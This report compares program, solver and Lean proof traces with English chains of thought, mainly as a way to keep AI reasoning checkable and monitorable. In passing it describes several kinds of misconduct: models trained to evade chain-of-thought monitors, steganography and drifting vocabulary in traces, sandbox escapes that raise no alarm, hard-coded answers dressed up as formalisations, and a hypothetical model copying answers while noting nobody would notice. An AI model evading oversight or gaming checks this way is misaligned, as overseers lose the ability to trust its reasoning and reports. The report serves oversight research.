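# Formal and Semi-Formal Languages as Alternatives to English for Machine Reasoning Traces

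## Reasoning traces and the case for a language other than English

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its answer. When the trace is ordinary prose, usually English, people call it a chain of thought. The design of the models doesn't require English, so a model can also write its steps as a computer program, or as a proof in a proof assistant (software such as Lean, in which statements and proofs are code and the computer checks them). It can write a list of steps, each with declared inputs and outputs, or use a planning language, which describes each action by the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. A program can apply the rules of these languages mechanically, which it can't do for English. Whether that is useful depends on what the trace is for.

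### What the trace does for the model

Chains of thought started as a prompting technique. Users told a chat model to think step by step, and its answers improved. Developers now train reasoning models to write a chain of thought before answering, using reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make the traces that lead to good answers more likely. Schulz notes in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) that these models do better than models without this training, especially in mathematics, coding and logic.

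Part of the gain comes from how the models compute. Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. To produce a token, the model runs its input through a fixed stack of layers, and results move only upward through the stack. A result from a high layer can reach a low layer only if the model writes a token, which becomes input for the next pass. The model can do a short calculation within the stack, but a long enough series of steps, each of which depends on the one before, has to go through the written text. This is why *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers, calls the trace a form of working memory.

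But Schulz cites an experiment by Pfau and colleagues in which models benefited from a chain of thought made of meaningless filler tokens. The extra positions alone let the models do more computation. So a trace in any language, however strict, can leave out some of the model's computation.

### Why overseers read it

People read traces to find mistakes and to see what a model is about to do. At scale, a program reads them instead. Korbak and colleagues describe a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads the trace and other relevant information and flags anything suspicious, so that someone can block the action, replace it or examine it more closely.

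Monitoring reasoning traces works better than one might expect because developers train models with a reward that depends on the final answer, and nobody grades the trace. A trace may therefore contain things that training would punish in an answer. Korbak and colleagues give examples from earlier experiments: "Let's hack", "Let's sabotage", and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested monitoring with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought predicted the model's behaviour substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs.

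Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's thinking might appear in its trace. On hard tasks, the model has to write its thinking down because it needs the trace as working memory. On easier tasks, it may do so anyway because of a tendency it acquired in training. The second reason is less reliable, since a model could lose or override that tendency.

### The van problem, in English

This report uses the same small problem as an example for every language, starting with English. A van starts at A with a full tank of 9 litres. The roads are one-way: A to B takes 4 litres, B to C takes 3, and C to A takes 5. B sells fuel only in a fixed amount of 4 litres. The van must unload three parcels at C and return to A. How should it go?

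Without refuelling the loop needs 12 litres, so the van has to buy fuel at B. The level in the tank is then 9 at the start, 5 on reaching B, 9 after buying, 6 at C, and 1 back at A. A model's chain of thought for this might read:

> The whole loop takes 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 litres and the tank only holds 9, so the van has to buy fuel on the way. It gets to B with 5 litres and adds 4, which is enough to finish the trip. It reaches C with 6, drops off the three parcels, and returns to A with 1 litre left.

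The answer is right and most readers would accept it, but the sentence "It adds 4 litres there, which is enough to finish the trip" is ambiguous. It is false if "which" refers to the 4 litres, because the rest of the trip takes 8, and true if "which" refers to all the fuel in the tank after the purchase. The trace never gives the number that would settle this, the 9 litres in the tank on leaving B. Readers fill it in without noticing, so they can't tell whether the model used the right quantity or reached the right answer by luck.

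Besides being ambiguous in this way, English traces can't be checked by a program using fixed rules. A script could pick out "4 + 3 + 5 = 12" and confirm the sum, but it couldn't tell whether those were the right numbers to add, or whether "so the van has to buy fuel" follows. A chain-of-thought monitor, which is a second language model, can judge such things, but it doesn't apply fixed rules either, and a model can learn to evade it. Schulz recounts tests in which Emmons and colleagues gave reasoning models more and more help in evading a monitor: an explanation of the monitoring, strategies for hiding, private scratch space, automated search for new tricks, and finally reinforcement learning against the monitor. With enough reinforcement learning, the models evaded the monitor completely.

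English also has many wordings for the same thing. "It gets to B with 5 litres" could also be written "Five litres are left at B" or "On arrival at B the tank is down to 5". A model could choose among these wordings by a private code and so pass information to a later copy of itself, or to its own later steps, while an overseer saw only a statement about the van's fuel. This could happen without anyone planning it, because training strengthens any wording that happens to help the model reach a rewarded answer, whatever the reason it helps. The trace's capacity is the number of bits it could carry this way, and it can be estimated.

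Schulz lists three ways in which a trace can help the model while its content stays opaque to readers: steganography (hiding a message in innocent-looking text), linguistic drift (the model's usage moves away from ordinary language) and what he calls alien reasoning. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) summarises a documented case of drift found by Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who has read a great many chains of thought from frontier models. During training, words such as "craft", "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" became far more frequent than in normal English. Schoen estimated that they kept something near their usual meaning about a third of the time, and he couldn't say what they meant the rest of the time. In one trace, the phrase "disclaimer illusions" interrupted the mathematics, which then continued.

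A language with a fixed vocabulary would not allow the phrase "disclaimer illusions". That would keep the trace readable, but it wouldn't reveal what role the phrase had played in the model's reasoning.

### What changed in late 2026

For a while the evidence on English traces was fairly reassuring. In the 2025 evaluations, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning, at the scale then in use, did little harm to monitorability. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their chains of thought contained, which suggested they would also be bad at hiding things there.

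The later results suggest the opposite. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

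A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives AISI's figures. Without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student around 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was around 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at omitting from their traces whatever the testers explicitly told them to omit, though they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

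Another of the institute's experiments tested oversight without the reasoning trace. Models tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can access, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and the testers used a pre-release version with its safeguards off. Still, if monitoring actions is becoming less reliable, a readable trace matters more than before.

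OpenAI researchers also expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning traces as they scale. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better text prediction and some architectural changes improve models' ability to reason without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over what its chain contains. The researchers call their measures of these abilities imperfect proxies.

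*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures legibility (whether a reader can follow the trace) separately from coverage (whether the trace contains the reasoning that the answer needed). Schoen's stray vocabulary and the ambiguous sentence about the van are failures of legibility, and a stricter language is a plausible remedy for both. The 40-minute problems threaten coverage, where a stricter language helps much less. A program can reject a proof with a missing step, so the written argument will be complete, but the model may have found the answer without writing anything and composed the argument afterwards. The case for formal traces is therefore stronger for checking work than for detecting intent, and the late-2026 findings have widened that gap.

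### What makes a language formal

In a formal language, explicit rules fix which sentences are allowed and what they mean, and a program can apply those rules. A checker is a program that accepts or rejects a trace by such rules, without a language model's judgement. A semi-formal language has a fixed structure that a program can read, with free text inside some of its parts. One step of the van's trip might look like this:

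`refuel | at: B | before: 5 | after: 9 | note: enough to finish the trip`

A checker can confirm that 5 plus the 4 litres on sale makes 9, and that 9 fits in the tank. It cannot check the note, which still contains the original ambiguity.

"The checker accepted it" can mean several things, depending on what the checker checks. For example, the fuel level on reaching B should be `fuel = 9 - 4`.

- Syntax is the form of a sentence. `fuel = 9 -` breaks off in the middle, and any checker will refuse it.
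- Types are the kinds of thing that may go together. `fuel = 9 - B` has acceptable syntax but subtracts a town from a number of litres. Only a language that keeps track of types is sure to refuse it before anything runs.
- Meaning is what the sentence amounts to under the rules. `fuel = 9 + 4` has good syntax and good types, and it makes the van gain fuel by driving. To catch it, the checker needs a rule that driving uses fuel up, and somebody has to have written that rule.

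Translation fidelity, meaning whether the formal statement matches the original problem, is a separate question from all three. Suppose the question had left out that the roads are one-way. Then the van could also go from A to C, on to B to refuel, and home, with fuel levels of 9, 4, 1, 5 and 1. An English question can leave the direction of the roads open, but a formal version has to specify it. A checker will accept a correct solution to either formal version.

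### Where the formal language comes in

"The model reasons in Lean" or "the model reasons in code" can describe quite different arrangements, and they entitle an overseer to different conclusions.

In the strict sense, the model reasons in the formal language, so the program or proof is itself the trace, with no English before it. The checker then accepts the same text that the model had as its working memory. If the problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing, the overseer can conclude that the checked text carried some of the computation. If the problem is easy enough to solve without writing, as the van problem is for any current model, the overseer learns only that the written argument holds. Separate tests of faithfulness are needed to determine whether the argument produced the answer.

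This arrangement has drawbacks besides any loss of accuracy. Korbak and colleagues count training a model to "adhere to a certain style" among the pressures that might make a trace a less faithful record of how the model decides, and requiring a formal language is about as strong a demand on style as one could make. A language with words only for towns, parcels and litres also cannot express "Let's sabotage", so the overseer gains an argument that a program can check but loses a place where intent used to show. Blocking English in the part of the output set aside for thinking is not enough to prevent reasoning in English, since, as Schulz points out, a model can use its reply to the user as a chain of thought. It could presumably use comments in a program the same way.

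A model can also alternate between English and pieces of code or proof, often getting back the result of running or checking each piece before it continues. The overseer can trust the accepted pieces as far as the checker's rules go, and can often narrow down a mistake to the stretch between two of them. But someone still has to read the English, because that is where the model decides what to try next and what a result means for the task.

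A formal trace is most likely to mislead when the model thinks in English and translates afterwards. Users should expect this by default when they ask a reasoning model for an answer in Lean or Python, because such a model writes its usual chain of thought first. The checker then verifies only the translation. Suppose the model submits the levels 9, 5, 9, 6, 1 and the checker confirms every step. In its English thinking, the model may have worked them out leg by leg, or it may have found a file with the answers, copied them, and remarked that nobody would notice. The checker accepts the same five numbers either way. The English thinking therefore needs as much monitoring as it would without a formal version, and a developer who discards it because the translation passed has deleted the only text that could have revealed the copying.

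## Traces that a computer runs: programs and solver inputs

In program-of-thought, the model writes its reasoning as a program, an interpreter (software that carries out code line by line) runs it, and whatever the program prints is the answer. The model has to read the question, pick out the quantities and decide what to do with them, but it doesn't have to do the sums. For the van, it might write this in Python:

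```python
tank = 9
a_to_b, b_to_c, c_to_a = 4, 3, 5
sold_at_b = 4

reach_b = tank - a_to_b
leave_b = reach_b + sold_at_b
reach_c = leave_b - b_to_c
back_at_a = reach_c - c_to_a
print(reach_b, leave_b, reach_c, back_at_a)
```

The interpreter prints `5 9 6 1`, where 9 is the fuel in the tank on leaving B. The English trace omitted that number, but the program's next line uses it. The model had already decided that the van should buy fuel before writing the line for `leave_b`, and the program only computes what follows from that decision.

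### Program-of-thought in 2022

Two groups published the idea in November 2022. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, a few example questions with Python programs as their solutions, and then asked it new questions. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it solved 72.0% this way and 65.6% with a chain of thought. When they replaced one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits, it solved 61.2% with programs and 23.1% with a chain of thought. They compared 25 of these chain-of-thought solutions with the ones for the original, smaller numbers, and the steps were nearly identical in 16 cases, so the errors came mostly from arithmetic.

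In another test, Gao and colleagues removed the interpreter. The model wrote the same kind of program but had to give the result itself, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell to 23.2%, far below its accuracy when reasoning in English. So the gain came from running the code, and writing in Python did not improve the model's reasoning. Other formats that look like code may not help either if nothing runs them.

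Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) named the method in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. They measured an average gain of around 12 points over chains of thought on eight sets of mathematical and financial questions. The largest gains were on financial reports, where the numbers run into the millions. Some questions still needed reasoning in prose after the program had run. In one, the program calculated that two trains meet after 2.05 hours, and the model then had to convert that to a time of day.

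Chen and colleagues also found that the model relied on parts of the program that the interpreter ignores. When they replaced meaningful variable names with `a`, `b` and `c`, accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 71.6% to 60.2%. When they asked for a single equation instead of a series of steps, it dropped to 45.8%. The names seem to help the model keep track of what each number stands for, so even this formal trace contains some English that the model uses but no interpreter checks.

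Comments are a bigger gap. Without example programs to imitate, the model sometimes reasoned in comments instead of code, and Chen and colleagues had to lower the probability of the `#` character, which starts a comment in Python. They also stopped the programs from importing extra modules, because a program can do damage when run, such as by deleting files, which is also why a model's traces need to run in a sandbox.

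### Letting a solver find the answer

A Python program of this kind spells out a procedure, while a solver takes facts and conditions describing the problem and searches for the answer itself. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) argued in *Logic-LM* that programs suit calculation but are awkward for reasoning by cases or by elimination. In their system, a language model translates the question into logical formulas, a solver derives the conclusion, and a last step turns the result back into English. If the solver returns an error message, the model uses it to revise the formulas.

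Here is the van problem for Z3, a widely used solver that Microsoft developed and that people can call from Python:

```python
from z3 import Ints, solve

buys, reach_b, leave_b, reach_c, back_at_a = Ints(
    "buys reach_b leave_b reach_c back_at_a")

solve(buys >= 0,
      reach_b == 9 - 4,
      leave_b == reach_b + 4 * buys,
      leave_b <= 9,
      reach_c == leave_b - 3,
      back_at_a == reach_c - 5,
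      reach_c >= 0,
      back_at_a >= 0)
```

`Ints` declares the five unknowns as whole numbers, and the order of the conditions makes no difference. Z3 finds `buys = 1`, with the same levels as before: 5, 9, 6 and 1. With no purchase the van would get home with −3 litres, and with two it would leave B with 13 litres in a 9-litre tank. This time Z3, rather than the model, determined that the van should refuel. If the condition `buys != 1` is added, Z3 finds no solution, which proves that one purchase is the only possibility.

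*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used a similar design for questions about whether a conclusion follows from some premises. A model translated each sentence into first-order logic, which describes objects and their properties with phrases such as "for all" and "there is". A theorem prover, Prover9, then returned True, False or Uncertain. The system translated each problem ten times and took the majority answer. On ProofWriter, a set of computer-generated puzzles, GPT-4 reached 98.3% with the prover, about 26 points more than with a chain of thought. When the models wrote the formulas and then drew the conclusion themselves, they did no better than when they answered straight away. As with Codex and Python, most or all of the gain came from the software that processed the notation.

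On FOLIO, a set of puzzles that experts wrote in more natural English, GPT-4 scored 72.5% with the prover and 75.3% in prose, a difference that could be chance. But GPT-4 made different kinds of mistakes with each method. In one problem, the premises were that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. The formulas didn't include the fact that Harry is a person, so Prover9 answered Uncertain. In prose, GPT-4 found "no evidence" that platypuses are reptiles and declared the statement false, though the premises left it open. With the prover, GPT-4 missed more true and false conclusions but was more often right when it answered True or False. The accuracy scores don't show this advantage, which matters to an overseer who would rather get no answer than a wrong one.

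### What a successful run guarantees

When the Python program runs, the overseer knows that the printed numbers follow from the lines above them. When a solver returns a solution, the solution satisfies every condition in the list, and when a prover returns True, the conclusion follows from the formulas. Running the trace therefore checks the arithmetic and the deduction, which readers of an English trace have to check themselves.

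A correct run doesn't guarantee that the model translated the question into the program correctly. If the model had declared the unknowns in the Z3 version as real numbers instead of whole numbers, Z3 could return `buys = 0.75`, meaning 3 litres, and the van would get home with an empty tank. This meets every condition in the program, but B doesn't sell fuel in that amount. The Python program doesn't check the size of the tank. If B sold fuel in lots of 6 litres, the program would still print `5 11 8 3`.

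Mistakes of this kind are common. Chen and colleagues examined 198 answers marked wrong on a set of financial questions. The program started from the wrong values in 47% of them, did the wrong computation in 33%, and did both in another 15%. They thought the remaining 5% were right. An interpreter will run almost all programs with these errors.

Sending error messages back to the model mainly helps it write translations that the prover can process. When Pan and colleagues did this on FOLIO, the share of GPT-4's translations that the prover could process rose from 79.9% to 85.8%, while accuracy on those translations fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. Checking whether a translation matches the question requires other methods.

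A program can also pass every check without formalising anything. The one-line program `print(5, 9, 6, 1)` gives the right output for the van. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) found reasoning models doing this on scheduling tasks. The model solved the problem in its chain of thought, then wrote a program that contained the answer and no constraints. Pan and colleagues call solver-based reasoning faithful, meaning that the conclusion follows from the written steps, but a hard-coded answer trivially meets that standard.

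In 2022 there was less reason to worry that a model had already solved the problem before writing the program. Codex wrote no chain of thought first, and it was so bad at arithmetic with large numbers that the program must have done much of the calculation. Reasoning models do write a chain of thought first. When Amonkar and colleagues labelled what DeepSeek-R1 wrote before its programs, fewer than half of the samples were mainly about code. In most of the others, the model was trying to solve the problem directly.

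### Comparing four solver languages

Logic-LM and LINC differ not only in language but also in solver, number of attempts, and handling of failed translations. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, 2025) changed only the formal language used in the instructions and the worked example. Seven models, from about 8 billion parameters up to the 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, received the same puzzles with the same eight styles of prompt. They got one attempt, with no voting and no retries after errors. The puzzles came from ProofWriter, FOLIO and ProntoQA, which is computer-generated like ProofWriter. The experiment used 305,760 queries.

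They split accuracy into two factors:

overall accuracy = share of translations that parse × share of those that give the right answer

The split also helps in reading other people's results. In the Logic-LM experiments, 32.6% of GPT-4's translations of law school admission questions parsed, and 60.0% of those led to the right answer. Translation alone therefore answered 19.6% of the questions correctly, well below the 35.1% that GPT-4 scored in prose. The published score is 43.0% because Logic-LM fell back on a prose chain of thought whenever a translation failed to parse, which was about two thirds of the time.

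For the four languages, Beiser and colleagues report these averages:

| Language | What the model writes | Typical errors | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | Formulas in the usual logical symbols | Misplaced brackets; one predicate with varying numbers of arguments | 65.3% |
| NLTK | The same logic, in the notation of a Python library | As above | 60.4% |
| Answer set programming | Rules, with two kinds of negation | Mixing up the two negations | 53.9% |
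| Pyke | If-then rules | Missing line breaks | 45.8% |

The averages cover only ProntoQA and ProofWriter, so they don't reflect a limit of the two lower-scoring languages, answer set programming and Pyke. Neither can practically express the features of classical logic that FOLIO needs, so Beiser and colleagues tested only the top two languages on it.

First-order logic and NLTK use the same prover and can express the same things, so the five-point gap between them comes from notation. That gap isn't much bigger than the uncertainty (each average has a standard error of nearly 3 points), but the 20-point gap between first-order logic and Pyke is hard to attribute to chance. Many of the errors are also superficial. For example, answer set programming has one sign for "this is false" and another for "nothing shows this to be true", and models produced combinations such as `-not p1(wren)`, which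 the grammar doesn't allow. Beiser and colleagues suspect that the ranking reflects how much of each language the models saw in training.

The ranking doesn't hold for every model. Llama-8B averaged 55% in NLTK and 7% in answer set programming, while DeepSeek-R1 did best in answer set programming, at 89%, when allowed long enough outputs. So a developer choosing a language should test it on the model they plan to use and expect the wording of the prompt to matter a good deal.

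The strongest models had little to gain from any of the four, since their best prose runs already scored 99.8% (DeepSeek-V3), 99.0% (DeepSeek-R1) and 99.2% (a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model). Smaller models improved more. Ministral-8B's best score rose from 86.6% in prose to 100% in first-order logic. However, each best formal score came from sixteen runs and each best prose score from two, and Ministral's average in first-order logic was 75.9%.

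### Whether strong models still need a solver

Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models...*, found the same ceiling with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's reasoning model. Adding a solver changed each model's average accuracy across three standard puzzle sets by less than a percentage point, and two of the four models did slightly worse. In 2023, adding a solver had raised GPT-4's accuracy by about 12 points on two of the same sets.

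These puzzles need at most about five steps of deduction, so Wang and colleagues generated longer ones. The two methods were equally accurate up to five steps. At 14 to 17 steps, the solver version was 14 points more accurate. It kept 76.7% of the accuracy it had on the shortest problems, while prose kept 62.2%. The comparison may understate the solver's advantage because, as a quality check, the researchers discarded every generated problem on which a language model's prose answer disagreed with the solver's. This removed some of the problems that are hard to solve in prose.

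Amonkar and colleagues got a less favourable result on problems about calendars, trips, meetings and logic grids. Writing a program or solver input did worse than answering directly in roughly two thirds of the 24 combinations of model and task, even though the models could revise a failed program up to five times. Accuracy also fell as problems got harder. In 10 of 12 combinations, models writing Python solved the most constrained fifth of the problems less than half as often as the least constrained fifth.

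The two studies made problems harder in different ways. A long deduction from short, clear sentences is ideal for a solver, because the solver does the search instead of the model. A schedule with many constraints gives the model more to translate, and it can get each constraint wrong. Most of the errors in meaning that Amonkar and colleagues examined were constraints that the model had written down incorrectly, such as a meeting time of 9:16 that should have been 9:18. Wang and colleagues found that the performance of their solver version also declined as the number of facts and rules grew, though more slowly than that of prose.

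All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are presumably better both at translating problems for a solver and at reasoning in prose. A solver's deduction can still be checked, and on short problems that is now the main reason to use one, because the accuracy gain has mostly disappeared.

### Which format suits which reasoning

Most of these puzzles are deductive, and deductive problems suit formal languages best. In *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of 66 tasks, each in prose, Python, Z3 and a format they call CSP (constraint satisfaction problem), which lists variables, their possible values and the conditions on them. Except for the reasoning model QwQ-32B, models became less accurate as they moved from prose towards CSP. GPT-4o averaged 66.7% in prose, 64.0%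 in Python, 54.5% in Z3 and 53.0% in CSP.

Jiang and colleagues broke down GPT-4o's results by task and found large differences that those averages hide. Python did best on tasks with a definite structure or a state that changes step by step, such as matching nested brackets, sorting words, or following objects as people swap them. The van's fuel level is also a state that changes step by step. Z3 did best on strict logic, such as spotting formal fallacies. CSP did well at putting things in order and came first on law school admission questions, which tend to state their conditions explicitly.

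Program-of-thought became known for its results on GSM8K, but reasoning in prose now gave the best results on that benchmark. Jiang and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers had tuned their methods to mathematics, and that newer models have seen much mathematical reasoning in ordinary language.

They also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on solutions in one format at a time and tested it in all four. Only training on Python solutions raised scores in every format, by 4.2 points in prose, 13.3 in Python, 8.4 in Z3 and 11.2 in CSP. Training on CSP solutions raised the CSP score by 28.1 points from a very low start, but lowered scores by 15.8 points in Python and 8.9 in Z3.

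Jiang and colleagues suggest that Python generalised best because models see a lot of code in their initial training, but this is a guess. Similar syntax can't be the whole explanation, because the CSP solutions use a Python library and look like Python, yet they made the model worse at ordinary programs. Python solutions may also help by showing the intermediate steps, which a list of constraints leaves to the solver, but nobody tested that here.

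### Weighing evidence

Prose did better on tasks that depend on how people use language, such as recognising humour or a style of writing, and on several tasks that ask for a likely explanation or a general rule. Chen and colleagues had made a similar conjecture in 2022, that program-of-thought would not be the best choice for commonsense questions.

Suppose that in the van problem, one driver reports that the pump at B is broken, and another claims to have filled up there this morning. In English, a model can consider which report is more recent, whether the first driver might have meant a different pump, and how bad it would be to get stuck at B. A program has to begin with something like `pump_works = 0.8`. The interpreter will multiply correctly by 0.8 or 0.3, but it can't check which is the better estimate.

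*MuSR* (2023), a benchmark for reasoning that involves soft judgements, includes a task in which the model reads about a group of people and assigns them to jobs. In the program-of-thought version, the prompt tells the model to give each person a number for skill at each job, give each pair a number for how well they work together, and add up the scores for each option. The computer does the addition, which is the easy part. The model has to judge from hints in the story how skilled each person is before it writes the first line of the program. If it explains that judgement, it does so in a comment or in the English before the program, and an overseer has to read and assess the explanation like any other chain of thought.

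## Traces written in a proof assistant

The Python program for the van calculates the result of one fuel purchase, but a proof can cover every possible purchase. A proof assistant checks each step of the proof. The most popular proof assistant among mathematicians is Lean, which is also a programming language. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, chose Lean mainly for Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of checked mathematics that covers most of an undergraduate degree and a good part of graduate school.

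### How Lean checks a proof

Every value in Lean has a type. The number 5 has the type `Nat`, the natural numbers. Statements are also types. TheEnglish statement "12 is greater than 9" is written as the type `12 > 9`, and the values of that type are its proofs. A false statement such as `9 > 12` is a type with no values. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q.

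In Lean, a proof is an expression, or term, and checking it means checking that it has the right type. Compilers for many ordinary languages do something similar when they reject code that subtracts text from a number. Lean's kernel, a fairly small program, does the checking by taking a statement and a term and accepting or rejecting them.

People and models rarely write terms by hand, because even simple proofs get long. Instead, they write tactics, short commands that build the term. Some tactics are large programs that search for a proof by trial and error and may well contain bugs. These bugs do no harm as long as the kernel works, because it checks every term a tactic builds.

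### The van problem in Lean

The solution to the van problem rests on two facts. The loop takes more fuel than the tank holds, and with 4 litres from B the level stays between 0 and 9.

```lean
theorem needs_fuel : 4 + 3 + 5 > 9 := by decide

def levels (bought : Int) : List Int :=
  [9, 9 - 4, 9 - 4 + bought, 9 - 4 + bought - 3, 9 - 4 + bought - 3 - 5]

theorem stays_in_range : ∀ x ∈ levels 4, 0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 9 := by decide
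```

For statements that a fixed procedure can settle, the tactic `decide` runs the procedure and turns a positive result into a proof. `∀ x ∈ levels 4` means "for every x in the list `levels 4`". That list is 9, 5, 9, 6 and 1, and `decide` compares each number with both limits. With `levels 0` the list would end in −3, and `decide` would report that the statement is false.

The Python program could have confirmed as much by printing the numbers. The next theorem is about every whole number of litres that the van might buy:

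```lean
theorem safe_amounts (b : Int)
    (fits : 5 + b ≤ 9) (home : 0 ≤ 5 + b - 3 - 5) :
    3 ≤ b ∧ b ≤ 4 := by
  constructor
  · omega
  · omega
```

The theorem is that if the fuel fits in the tank and the van gets home, then the van bought 3 or 4 litres. The goal has two halves joined by "and", so its proof is a pair. `constructor` builds the pair with both halves missing, and `omega`, a procedure for arithmetic on whole numbers, fills in each half. Z3 could settle this too, but its users normally have to trust the whole solver, whereas `omega` has to produce a term that the kernel accepts. The theorem allows 3 litres because it leaves out the fact that B sells fuel only in lots of 4.

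`Int` stands for the integers, which are needed here because the van's fuel level can come out negative. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 5 comes out as 0. If `levels` used natural numbers, a van that bought nothing would get home with 0 litres instead of −3. Lean would then accept a proof that the van stays in range without refuelling, even though it also accepts the proof that the loop takes more than a full tank.

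### "Sorry" and added axioms

Lean has a built-in placeholder, `sorry`, that can stand in for any proof, and the file still compiles, though with a warning. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) describes how mathematicians use it to state their theorems and sketch the proofs first, then return to fill the gaps. This would be useful in a reasoning trace because a program can find a step marked `sorry`, whereas an English argument might skip the step with "clearly".

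Technically, `sorry` is an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians group related objects and treat them as equal, and `Classical.choice` picks a member of any type that has one. Anyone can add more, even a false one such as `axiom cheat : 9 > 12`, which makes it possible to prove anything because a false assumption implies every statement.

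The command `#print axioms stays_in_range` lists every axiom that theorem depends on, including those it inherits from earlier theorems. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, explains that `sorryAx` in the list means part of the proof is missing, and that any axiom beyond the standard three needs an explanation.

### How models write Lean

Most current provers reason in prose first and write Lean afterwards. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. Some agents read the source papers and draft a blueprint, a plan in ordinary mathematical language that divides the result into definitions and lemmas (smaller theorems used to prove the main one). Other agents translate each entry into a Lean statement. Then up to eight provers work in parallel, each on one lemma. A prover writes a proof, compiles it, reads the error messages and tries again.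 All these agents are general-purpose language models, so any reasoning they write between edits is in prose.

Lean is therefore usually the output of the reasoning rather than the language in which it is done, and the Lean proof can differ from the reasoning that led to it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written proof. A Lean proof may also contain hardly any reasoning. For example, `by decide` proves that the van stays in range but doesn't explain why it should refuel. Lean also treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable.

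Some provers stay closer to Lean, choosing one tactic at a time and checking what remains to be proved before choosing the next. Asher and colleagues also expect planning to move into Lean, because the blueprint takes work to keep up to date and now holds strong models back. They would replace it with a graph of Lean statements that the agents extend as they work. A program could then read the plan's structure, but the agents' reasons for choosing that plan would presumably still be in prose.

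### What writing in Lean costs

*CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang et al., 2026) compared prose and Lean on 778 textbook exercises in optimisation and numerical methods. The models received the Lean statements and only had to write the proofs. In prose, they got between 70.0% and 83.8% right at the first attempt. In Lean, with 32 attempts at each exercise, the best of them (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) solved 19.67% and GPT-5.4 solved 11.70%.

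Lean rejects skipped steps that a grader of prose might accept, so part of this gap comes from the stricter standard. But many of the errors had to do with Lean itself. Of the failed proofs, 72.6% had trouble with the library, such as calls to lemmas that don't exist, and 50.8% had trouble with types and other details of Lean's notation. In 71.5%, the model had failed to divide the proof into manageable parts or had lost its way in a long one. (Many proofs failed in more than one way.)

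GPT-5.4 did much better as an agent that could compile its proofs and look things up, solving 44.00% of the exercises. It used about 1.96 million tokens per exercise, compared with 0.26 to 0.70 million for the models that made 32 separate attempts. Two systems built for theorem proving were tested on a sample of 200 exercises, with up to eight hours for each. M2F solved 71.5% and Aristotle solved 62.5%. M2F's score is just inside the range for prose, so enough searching seems to recover most of the lost accuracy, but it takes more time and tokens.

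*ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) divided textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in analysis, the theory behind calculus, into 26,116 steps and asked models to prove single steps, each given with everything the solution had established before it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each proved 87.86% of a sample of 280 steps within eight attempts, but only 21.43% and 13.93%, respectively, of the 280 full exercises those steps came from.

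The median exercise has seven steps. If each step succeeded independently at the single-step rate, the model would complete about 40% of seven-step exercises, so accumulated step failures probably don't explain the whole drop. With a whole exercise, the model also has to find the steps. It had the same limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt as for a single step, which must have lowered its success rate.

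The high score on single steps is encouraging for an overseer who wants a trace that alternates between English and Lean. However, ProofGap doesn't test the whole process, because it gives the models steps already written in Lean. A live system would also have to translate each step into Lean, and a wrong translation could make a bad step pass or a good one fail.

SorryDB comes closer to everyday work. Its test consists of 1,000 gaps that people had left as `sorry` in real Lean projects. Letson and colleagues report these results and costs for all 1,000:

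| Model | Method | Solved | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32 separate attempts | 13.2% | 8 million | $313 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 separate attempts | 15.4% | 17 million | $1,101 |
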